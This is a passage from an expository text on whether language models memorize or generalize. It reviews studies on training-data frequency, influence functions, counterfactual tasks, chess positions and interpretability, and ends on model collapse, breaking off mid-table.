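A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, however often each number occurs in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Its training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number appears. They then compared accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth. The table gives results for prompts with 16 worked examples. (For the unit conversions, they counted how often the number occurs near the unit, and each tenth contains only about eight to ten numbers.)

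| Task | Average accuracy (%) | Gap between common and rare (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Minutes to seconds | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Decades to years | 100 | 0 |

GPT-J's accuracy gap of 73.3 points in multiplication means that it got at least 73.3 per cent right for the most common numbers and at most 26.7 per cent for the least common. Even the least common numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data.

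Common numbers may also be easier to multiply. The numbers people write most often tend to be small or round. You can work out 20 × 18 by doubling 18 and adding a zero, but 23 × 18 takes more steps. A person doing mental arithmetic would probably also be more accurate with the common numbers, without having memorized any of the answers.

Comparing neighbouring numbers partly controls for size. GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24. But 24 also has more factors and is the number of hours in a day, so the two numbers differ in more than frequency. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that they may have missed other explanations. Establishing a cause would require training runs that differ only in how often a number occurs in the data.

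The gap disappears in the last row of the table. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and GPT-J did this perfectly for both common and rare numbers. So a model whose accuracy depends on frequency in one task may still have learned a rule for another.

### Facts and reasoning

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, extended the method from single numbers to pairs of phrases. Suppose a question contains "capital of Hungary" and the answer is "Budapest". They counted how often both phrases occur in the same training document and divided by how often the first occurs at all:

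P(answer phrase | question phrase) = count of both together / count of question phrase

They then checked whether the model gave higher probabilities to answers that score higher on this measure, and they call this correlation distributional memorization. This is a looser notion of memorization than the one Morris and colleagues measured in bits, because a model that had learned a true general pattern would also tend to follow the frequencies in its training text.

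The main tests used Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile and have up to 12 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 for short phrases and rose with model size. On MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, it was weaker and fell as the models got larger. The researchers found no significant correlation on translation or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They conclude that factual recall relies more on memorization, and reasoning more on generalization.

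The mathematics result only weakly supports that conclusion, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the problems, too few to show how successful reasoning works. The translation result is more informative. Larger models produced more pairs of phrases that never occur together in any training document, so they were not just repeating pairings they had seen.

Translation still improved with the number of relevant phrase pairs in the training text. Of the six languages tested, Hungarian had the fewest such pairs and French the most. French is also much more like English than Hungarian is, so part of the trend could again be due to some languages being harder to translate. The rest may be because the model is generally better at languages with more training text, in which case accuracy would depend on coverage even though the model isn't copying.

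### Which documents contribute to an answer

Counts show that two things go together, but they can't show which documents changed the model's answer. The exact way to find out is to remove a document, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents and a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

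1. For every weight in the trained model, compute how a small increase would change the log-loss on the answer. The resulting list of numbers is the answer's gradient.
2. Compute the same list for the training document.
3. Estimate how the weights would have shifted if the document had counted slightly more in training. The rest of the training text holds some weights in place more firmly than others, and a matrix H describes this resistance.
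4. Work out how that shift would change the log-probability of the answer.

In symbols:

influence = (gradient of answer) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of document)

Suppose a model had only one weight, with a gradient of −3 for the answer, a gradient of −2 for the document and a resistance of 4. Each unit of extra emphasis on the document would raise the weight by 2/4 = 0.5, which would raise the log-probability of the answer by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A negative result would mean the document made the answer less likely. With billions of weights, nobody can compute H exactly, so researchers approximate it.

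In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. Ranking all of a model's training text for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million passages, totaling 2.5 billion tokens.

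The answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages for 55 per cent of factual questions on the smaller model and 30 per cent on the larger. For mathematics questions, it appeared there only twice on the smaller model and never on the larger.

The influential passages for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, the 100 most influential passages included one with the formula or a program for it in 16 of 20 cases on the smaller model and in all 20 on the larger. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) for any two points. Passages that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas the influential passages for factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next. Some of the correlation between slope questions came from similar formatting, but control questions that looked alike and needed no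 reasoning mostly did not show it.

The absence of answers among the highly ranked passages is limited evidence, because the sample may have contained few complete answers to rank. In the rest of the sample, the researchers found a complete answer for only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, although they found answers to single steps for 13. The shared influence of passages that explain a method is better evidence, because we would expect it if the model used one procedure for many different numbers.

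Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead rely on rare passages missing from the sample, though they think this is unlikely for simple subtraction and multiplication. Their analysis also left out the later training that turned the models into assistants, and covered only some of the weights. Their questions came from tasks on which a model scored at least 80 per cent, so the study shows how models solve familiar kinds of problem, but not how far the procedures extend beyond those.

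### Exact matches

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, traces answers to training data much faster but doesn't show what caused them. It searches the full training data of the institute's OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). Its index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. For each position in an answer, it finds the longest passage starting there that occurs word for word in the training data. It displays the longer and more unusual matches, with up to ten source documents for each, in about 4.5 seconds.

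In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. One step in its solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appears verbatim in the training data. But anyone who solved the problem this way would write much the same line, and Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a match in the training data caused the output.

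A missing match doesn't prove originality either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on programs whose variables had been renamed, which a programmer would still recognize as the same code. Each new name breaks the match, so the tool finds only short fragments that many programs share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source far lower than another method did.

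Matches can show which parts of an answer overlap with the training text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to find such matches in an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. The model's intermediate reasoning contained 86 per cent of the matched tokens, and its final decisions contained only about 1 per cent. Decisions are usually short, which leaves little room for matches, so this is weak evidence that the model reached them independently of the training text.

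### Contamination

If a test was in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the score overstates the model's ability on new problems. Developers often check for contamination by searching the training text for long runs of words from the test. Wang and colleagues searched the Pile for matching runs of 8 and 14 words before using their four tests. Such searches miss paraphrases, and Ruis and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found reworded test questions in the training data can also affect scores.

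Contamination differs from ordinary familiarity. A model that has seen many slope problems may have learned how to calculate slopes, but a model that has seen the exact question may only be repeating the answer. Both models can get a perfect score. Researchers without access to the training data can tell them apart by changing the task so that a remembered answer would be wrong.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

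Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that models did well and changed an assumption in each. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where 25 + 36 is 62, instead of base 10, where it is 61. They invented a programming language identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0. In chess, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether an opening was legal.

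GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues infer that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures specific to the usual conditions. The presence of particular questions in the training data can't fully explain the gap, because many of the original tasks were simple, such as adding two-digit numbers.

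A model may also fail because it misread the new rule. To check for this, the researchers added simpler questions that depend on the same rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. If a model answers these correctly but gets the sums wrong, it probably understood the rule but failed to apply it throughout the task.

That check can't rule out that the altered tasks are harder. Anyone used to base 10 has to suppress a habit at each step of a sum in base 9, and people make mistakes when they do this too, even though carrying at nine is no harder in principle and the researchers chose bases that keep the sums similarly hard. Another task used logical arguments with premises that contradict common sense, much like the syllogisms that people judge wrongly when the conclusion is unbelievable. A drop in accuracy on an altered task shows that the usual version has an advantage, but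 without a human comparison it doesn't show that the advantage is larger for a model than for a person.

### Probable and improbable answers

Another way to vary familiarity is to keep the rule the same and change how likely the correct answer is as text. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding uses the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words, so a program that follows the rule would be equally accurate on both.

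In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and four colleagues predicted that language models would do worse when the correct output is improbable, because their training rewards them for predicting text. They also expected models to do worse on rare versions of common tasks. Experiments supported both predictions. The researchers still found it remarkable that next-word predictors can decode ciphers at all.

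A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. On shift ciphers, o1 decoded 92 per cent of the most probable messages correctly but only 47 per cent of the least probable.

However, most of the gap between common and rare versions of tasks had disappeared. Earlier models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters. The new model scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters. It also did about equally well at sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order.

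Scores that close to 100 per cent can hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made the sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". On this harder version, o1 did substantially better at ordinary sorting than at reverse sorting. On ciphers with improbable messages, it did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 12, which is rare. Shifting by 12 places is no harder than shifting by 13, so this gap is difficult to explain without o1's greater familiarity with the shift of 13.

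o1 may be less accurate on improbable messages because it uses a sensible strategy. When human codebreakers are unsure of one letter, they guess the letter that completes a real word. This helps with ordinary sentences but causes errors in strange ones. The effect still shows that o1 did not apply the rule exactly, because an exact decoder would have no uncertain letters to guess.

### Chess positions at three distances

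The most detailed test on recent models uses chess. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, created three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players.
- Nearby positions come from ten random legal moves by each side, starting from the usual setup, and do not occur in the database.
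- Random positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares, and could hardly arise in a real game.

There are so many possible chess positions that a random one is very unlikely to occur in any model's training data. The researchers described each position in a line of text and asked for the best move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, measured the loss from each move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum.

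The models were GPT-3.5 from 2023, GPT-4o from 2024, GPT-5 from August 2025, Gemini 3 Flash from December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. All ran with as little reasoning as their settings allow, except that GPT-5 also ran with moderate reasoning. (The researchers asked for each move in two notations. The figures for Gemini and Claude come from one and those for the GPT models from the other, so small differences between them mean little.)

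| Model | Illegal moves (%), familiar / nearby / random | Average loss in centipawns, familiar / nearby / random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 / 82.4 / 95.8 | 648 / 893 / 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 / 28.0 / 67.6 | 175 / 514 / 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 / 21.0 / 65.0 | 56 / 441 / 838 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 / 8.2 / 51.6 | 14 / 207 / 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 / 17.0 / 72.0 | 35 / 434 / 830 |
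| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 / 0 / 12.4 | 9 / 70 / 287 |

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. In random positions, when the GPT models without extended reasoning made legal moves, those moves were no better on average than legal moves picked at random. Claude's last figure for illegal moves is probably too high, because 40 per cent of its answers to random positions ran into a length limit. Of the answers that stayed within the limit, 54.3 per cent were illegal.

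Some of the loss in move quality comes from the positions themselves. The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, and gave it two seconds per move. It never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three sets, a factor of about 14. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss in random positions was about 15 times the loss in familiar ones. The ratio alone therefore doesn't distinguish a language model that depends on memory from a very strong player facing harder problems. (Random positions are presumably unfamiliar to Leela as well, so part of its own drop may have the same cause.)

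Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves, since the rules are the same in every position. A player who knows them may need longer on a strange board but should still be able to follow them. This is a good argument, but the player to move is in check in 54 per cent of the random positions, compared with 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it at once, which makes many otherwise legal moves illegal.

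Being in check accounts for most of the illegal moves in random positions, and for about 97 per cent of those by GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. It made illegal moves in 21.9 per cent of the random positions where it was in check and 0.9 per cent of the others. For models without extended reasoning, check is only part of the explanation. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7 per cent in nearby positions to 51.7 per cent in random ones when it was not in check.

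### What longer reasoning changes

Moderate reasoning improved GPT-5's play in all three sets, most in absolute terms in random positions, where average loss fell from 838 to 287 centipawns. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, because loss fell by 22.5 per cent per thousand tokens used in familiar positions but by only 3.8 per cent in random ones.

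This measure doesn't support such a strong conclusion. GPT-5 used an average of about 3,400 tokens on familiar positions, 11,800 on nearby ones and 17,000 on random ones. Harder problems take longer to solve, which lowers the gain per token whether or not the solver depends on memory. In the nearby positions, which are absent from the database, illegal moves fell from 21 per cent to none. Checking candidate moves against the rules would produce this improvement, while recalling known games seems unlikely to explain it.

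The researchers also report that progress on unfamiliar positions is slowing, based on their finding that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was only slightly better than GPT-4o. That comparison leaves out the main change between the two models, which is reasoning. GPT-4o has no reasoning setting, and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning had about two thirds less loss than GPT-4o in random positions.

### Comparison with people

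The chess study did not test human players, so nobody knows how much worse people would do on these positions. Strong players rely on recognizing familiar groups of pieces. Random boards mostly lack these groups, so strong players would probably choose weaker moves on them. On legality, Pleiss and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan asked experts and novices to detect a double check, an attack on the king by two pieces at once. When letters replaced the usual chess symbols, both groups became slower, but their error rates stayed below 1 per cent.

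That experiment is the nearest available comparison, but it changed how the pieces looked, while the chess study changed where they were placed. The people also had a simpler task, since they did not have to choose a move. The models read each board as a line of text. An unusual position gives an unusual string, which the tokenizer may split into unfamiliar tokens, so some errors may come from misreading the board. The researchers did not test other ways of describing the board. A fair comparison would give people the same positions as the same lines of text, without a board.

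### Where familiarity still matters

As models have improved, they sometimes use more tokens on less familiar tasks instead of making more errors. On second-letter acronyms, o1 was almost perfect but used far more tokens than on ordinary ones. In chess, GPT-5 played only legal moves in both familiar and nearby positions, but used more than three times as many tokens on the nearby ones. A benchmark that reports only the share of correct answers would not show these differences.

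People also slow down on unfamiliar problems, so a model that needs extra effort on them may still have a general rule. The extra effort matters in practice because a model with a token limit may stop before it has checked its answer. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in a fifth of the nearby positions, but it could avoid them entirely when it reasoned for longer.

In the hardest cases, accuracy was still lower on less familiar material, such as when o1 decoded improbable messages or GPT-5 responded to check on a random board. These tasks have exact rules, so better training or more checking of answers could close the remaining gaps. But reasoning can't derive an arbitrary fact from a rule. For example, Cohere's larger model correctly answered a question about the year the Beinecke Library opened. A model that answers such questions from its weights will always depend on whether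 its training text included the fact, and how often.

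## What is found inside trained models

A model that adds two numbers correctly may have followed a rule, blended the answers to similar sums or recalled the answer from training. Accuracy tests can provide evidence for one of these explanations, and researchers can also examine the intermediate values the model computes. They did this with the small networks that learned to add using rotations. It is harder in a large language model because the same weights are also used for thousands of other tasks.

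### Probing, intervening and tracing

As a model reads a passage, each layer computes a vector for every token. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. The simplest method, probing, looks for one piece of information in them. To find out whether a model registers that the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, you would

1. run the model on thousands of sentences and save the activations from one layer;
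2. label each sentence as singular or plural;
3. train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations;
4. test the probe on new sentences.

If a probe can accurately predict a piece of information from a model's activations, the activations contain that information. Millière and Buckner stress that this is only a correlation, because the model may never use what the probe finds. A vector of several thousand numbers retains much of the input, whether or not any later layer uses it. A powerful probe may also compute the result itself. If the activations contain two numbers, the probe could learn to add them, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had computed the sum.

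In the second method, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and others, who erased the information about number from a model's activations. The model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it must have been using that information. Interventions can mislead too, since the altered activations may be unlike any the model produces by itself, and almost any damage makes a model worse. An intervention is much more convincing if it produces a specific new answer that the researchers predicted.

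Circuit tracing tries to find the whole chain of steps in a circuit, the part of a network that causes a particular behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a stand-in for part of the model, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognizable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the final answer. They discarded the weak links, grouped related features by hand and then tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

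Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the traced circuit, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized the sentence would have no Texas step to replace. But the circuit also linked Dallas directly to Austin, so both inference and association contributed to the answer.

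### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku splits this sum between two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and they activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path deals only with last digits. Its features respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and they activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 is good enough to pick out 95 rather than 85 or 105.

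Interventions mostly confirmed this. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column, and the tens digit did not change. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the description is not exact.

When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the circuit contained no such procedure. The model had learned to explain addition from written explanations and had learned to add in some other way.

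The last-digit path is a small lookup table, and Lindsey and colleagues call its features that. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits needs only 100. Children who add in columns memorize much the same table and then apply it to any numbers. The model also uses the same entry for 6 and 9 whatever the tens digits are, which makes this part of the method an abstraction as defined earlier. The other path in the same calculation looks more like interpolation, since its features respond to ranges of nearby numbers.

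Haiku also uses the same table entry in texts that contain no written sum. In academic references to the journal *Polymer*, volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When Haiku predicts the year in such a reference, the feature for 6 and 9 is active, and swapping it for the feature for 9 and 9 changes the prediction to 1998. The feature is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. These texts look nothing like "36 + 59", so this reuse is better evidence of abstraction than the correct sum was.

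### Chiang's claim about arithmetic

Chiang concluded from GPT-3's errors on five-digit sums that it had not derived the principles of arithmetic. He was right that a model can have read about carrying and still not add that way, and Haiku is an example. But a model that doesn't carry may still have found some principle of arithmetic. Haiku's last-digit path is exact, works for any tens digits and also applies outside arithmetic problems. These properties do not fit the idea that the model stores a blurred copy of sums from the web.

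However, this evidence concerns two-digit sums, which GPT-3 also got right almost every time. The same method would not work for five-digit sums. For a sum of 95, the estimate has to be accurate to about 5 per cent. For 82,224, it would have to be accurate to about 0.006 per cent, or the middle digits would be guesses. If GPT-3 used a similar method, that would explain why it did well on short sums and gave plausible wrong answers to long ones. This is speculation, because the study did not trace GPT-3's circuits, but it would mean the errors were a sign of a limited procedure rather than lost detail.

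GPT-3's errors also don't show how accurate current models are on long numbers. A high score on long sums would refute the prediction that language models must fail at them. But it would not by itself show that a model had derived the general rule, because a model that writes out its steps can turn a long sum into many short ones. Chiang's claim may well be true of GPT-3 on long sums, but it is wrong as a general claim that language models learn no rules of arithmetic from text.

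### One circuit for three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts activated largely the same features for smallness, opposites and largeness in the middle of the network. Separate features detected the language of the prompt and selected the right word for the answer.

The researchers changed each part in turn:

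- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- They replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", again from English. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that register the language. The answer kept its meaning but appeared in the new language.

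The first swap worked only when the researchers raised the new features to about four times their normal strength or more, which pushed the model well outside its usual range. The overlap was also incomplete, since 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. English seems to be the default, because the shared features for largeness often promoted English words more directly than words in the other languages.

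To check whether this held beyond a few prompts, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and compared the features they activated with those activated by their translations. The first and last layers mostly had separate features for each language, while the middle layers had many more features that were shared across languages. Haiku had more shared features than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese, which have no letters in common.

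Training had to produce an internal space in which the spelling and language of "small", "petit" and "小" no longer matter, and a single procedure that works on what is left. A defender of the interpolation account could say that the three words lie close together in this space and that the model interpolates there, which may be a fair description. But in this case the interpolation account has to include the abstraction to explain the result.

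### Othello boards and planetary orbits

A model may also need to keep track of a situation that its training text never states. Othello is a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Researchers have trained networks only on lists of moves, then used probes to look for the board in the activations. The probes can recover it, but Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that the results depend on how you describe the board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others got different results when they described the discs by colour than when they described them relative to the player whose turn it was. Probes may be able to read several descriptions from the same activations, but they cannot show which one the network uses.

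Vafa and colleagues therefore tested what a network learns easily from a few new examples. They randomly labelled every possible board 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample of games labelled by the boards they led to, and looked at the labels it gave to other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give those games the same label. It should not consistently give matching labels to games that lead to different boards. The networks tended instead to group games by which moves were legal next. Two quite different boards can allow the same moves, and the original training had required only legal moves.

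The researchers ran a similar test in physics. They simulated planets orbiting suns, with orbits shaped like those of known planets outside our solar system, and trained a transformer to predict the positions. It did so accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small number of gravitational forces, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predicted forces were poor. When the researchers used software to search for a formula that fitted those predictions, the result was nonsensical, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

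The force predictions were poor even along the orbit of a single planet, where the mass is constant and the network only had to learn that the force points towards the sun and weakens with distance. Unknown masses therefore don't seem to fully explain the errors, though they could make it difficult to predict the size of forces across many solar systems. The force depends on the planet's mass, but its positions reveal very little about that mass because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around the same sun.

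Predicting an orbit does not require Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues note that Johannes Kepler predicted planetary positions very accurately from the geometry of ellipses, decades before Newton explained the orbits. The network may have found something like Kepler's geometry, but the researchers suspect it found a collection of rules of thumb for different kinds of orbit.

The probing results and these failures can both be correct. A probe shows that information about the board is present somewhere in the network, while the test with new labels shows whether further training readily builds on it. An Othello network might work out the board in its middle layers, use it to find the legal moves, and pass on only the moves. The board would then be present but hard to apply to anything else. This matters in practice, since Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their test also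 learned related new tasks better. But each of these networks was trained on a single kind of sequence, whereas language models are also trained on text about gravity. The study therefore shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee a usable general law, but not that language models lack one.

### Removing the weights used for recitation

The studies described so far looked at activations. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the weights themselves. Changing many weights slightly, in fixed proportions, moves the model along what researchers call a direction. The direction is curved if the log-loss rises steeply and flat if the log-loss hardly changes.

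For one memorized passage, some directions are sharply curved because a small change along them can stop the model from reciting the passage. These directions differ from passage to passage, so each is nearly flat when averaged over about 20 million tokens of text, while directions that many texts depend on stay curved. The researchers estimated this average for OLMo-2 7B and removed the flattest directions from part of each of three layers. They used a list of memorized passages to choose which layers to edit, but did not need one to sort the directions.

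Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9 per cent of a set of memorized training passages exactly, and afterwards it could complete 3.4 per cent. On a second set, of famous historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, by about 0.26 bits per token, and its effect on other tasks varied widely.

| Task | Score after the edit, as a percentage of the original |
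|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106 |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93 to 99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74 to 86 |
| Mathematics | 66 to 74 |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3 to 16 |

The edit seems to have lowered the mathematics score by damaging the model's ability to calculate, while leaving its ability to plan a solution intact. In one word problem, the edited model set out exactly the same steps as the original but then calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. On a set of university-level questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent.

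Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized the sums, or exact calculation may depend on directions that few other tasks use. Haiku's addition circuit makes the second more plausible, because a lookup entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is useful only when those digits meet. Averaged over ordinary text, such an entry would probably look flat even though it is part of a general method. This is only suggestive, since Haiku and OLMo are different models, but it is a reason not to read the table as a scale from memory to reasoning. The method sorts directions by how much of the text depends on them, so it may group a rarely used rule with memorized text.

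The pattern was similar for facts. Accuracy changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by as much as 78 per cent on the least common, such as a company and its chief executive.

The clearest separation came from an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of the pictures. Before the edit, it gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6 per cent of the mislabelled pictures and the true label for 10.5 per cent. Afterwards, these figures were 3.5 and 66.5 per cent, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network had already learned enough to classify most of the mislabelled pictures correctly, but the stored labels had overridden what it had learned, much as stored answers hid the new rule in the grokking experiments.

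### Concepts a model is ready to name

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) looked for concepts that a model uses but does not write down. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would alter the chance of the model producing that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to capture a general readiness to use the word rather than its role in one passage. These averages can be used to turn the activations at any point into a short list of words.

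In the middle layers, the words on the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done". In other tests, the list included words for a fault in the code the model was reading, or for the function of a protein given only as a string of letters. In the last layers, the lists changed to the words the model was about to produce.

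The important result for abstraction is that different tasks use the same representation. Researchers at Anthropic report that once the representation of "France" is active, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. This is more likely if the model applies general operations to a concept than if it stores finished sentences.

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Merullo and colleagues' edit had nearly the opposite effect, impairring recall from memory but preserving logic. The comparison is loose because the first study changed activations in a Claude model and the second changed weights in OLMo. Still, if recall and reasoning were the same process, it would be hard to damage each while mostly sparing the other.

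The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss an abstraction that has no short name, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". The lists are also mostly unreadable in the first third of the network.

### How much has been explained

Interventions have shown that models use some abstractions to produce their answers: whether a subject is singular or plural, the last digits of a sum, an intermediate step such as Texas, and the idea of an opposite in three languages. In each case, changing the model's internal state changed its behaviour in the expected way. The evidence for the Othello board in the work described here is weaker, because a probe detected the board but a test of whether the model uses it was mostly negative.

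Each abstraction has been tested only on a narrow range of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues mapped the addition features on numbers below 100 and carried out the swaps between languages on a few short prompts. They describe their cases as proof that a mechanism exists in a particular context, but not as a guarantee that it operates elsewhere. They may also have underestimated the degree of sharing, since the stand-in model may split one general mechanism into several features that look unrelated.

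The researchers obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained a small fraction of what the model did. The stand-in copies the original model's choices of which earlier tokens to draw on, so it does not explain how the model makes those choices. It reproduces the rest of the model's activity with an average error of about 22 per cent, and it can represent a long chain of steps as a few short ones that give the same answer. Tests on the original model catch some of these mistakes.

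Other groups have taken up the method. According to Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and Decode have worked together to replicate and extend it. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* compares a catalogue of circuits to a parts list for an engine, and argues that finding more circuits will not automatically explain a whole model. In GPT-2 Small, one of the most thoroughly studied language models, researchers needed 26 components in seven groups to explain how it picks the right name to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Current models can do far more than that, and for nearly all of their abilities, nobody yet knows how much depends on learned rules and how much on memorization.

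## Training on model output and by reinforcement

Chiang compared training language models on their own output to resaving a JPEG, and suspected that it would take a major breakthrough before the output was good enough to train on. He predicted that OpenAI would keep such text out of GPT-4's training data, but outsiders can't check this because the data are not public. Researchers have since trained models on model output in several ways, with very different results.

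### Copies of copies

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a chain of models in which each learned from the output of the one before. They first fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Then they cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on this dataset and generated another, and so on for nine generations.

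Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log-loss in bits, so lower is better. On real Wikipedia text, the first model had a perplexity of 34, or about 5.1 bits per token. Later models were 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text, the later models were only slightly worse than the first.

The researchers call this decline model collapse, and it starts with rare cases. Suppose a model has perfectly learned the frequencies in a large collection of sentences about birds, where one sentence in a thousand mentions the kakapo. If the model writes 1,000 new sentences, you would expect one about the kakapo, but the chance of getting none is

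(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

A model trained only on those sentences cannot learn that the kakapo exists. The bird might by chance appear twice instead, but a later generation can undo that gain, and once the bird disappears it cannot return. The table shows the chance that a bird has disappeared, assuming each generation writes 1,000 sentences and the next learns their frequencies perfectly.

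| Share of the original sentences | Lost after 1 generation (%) | Lost after 10 generations (%) |
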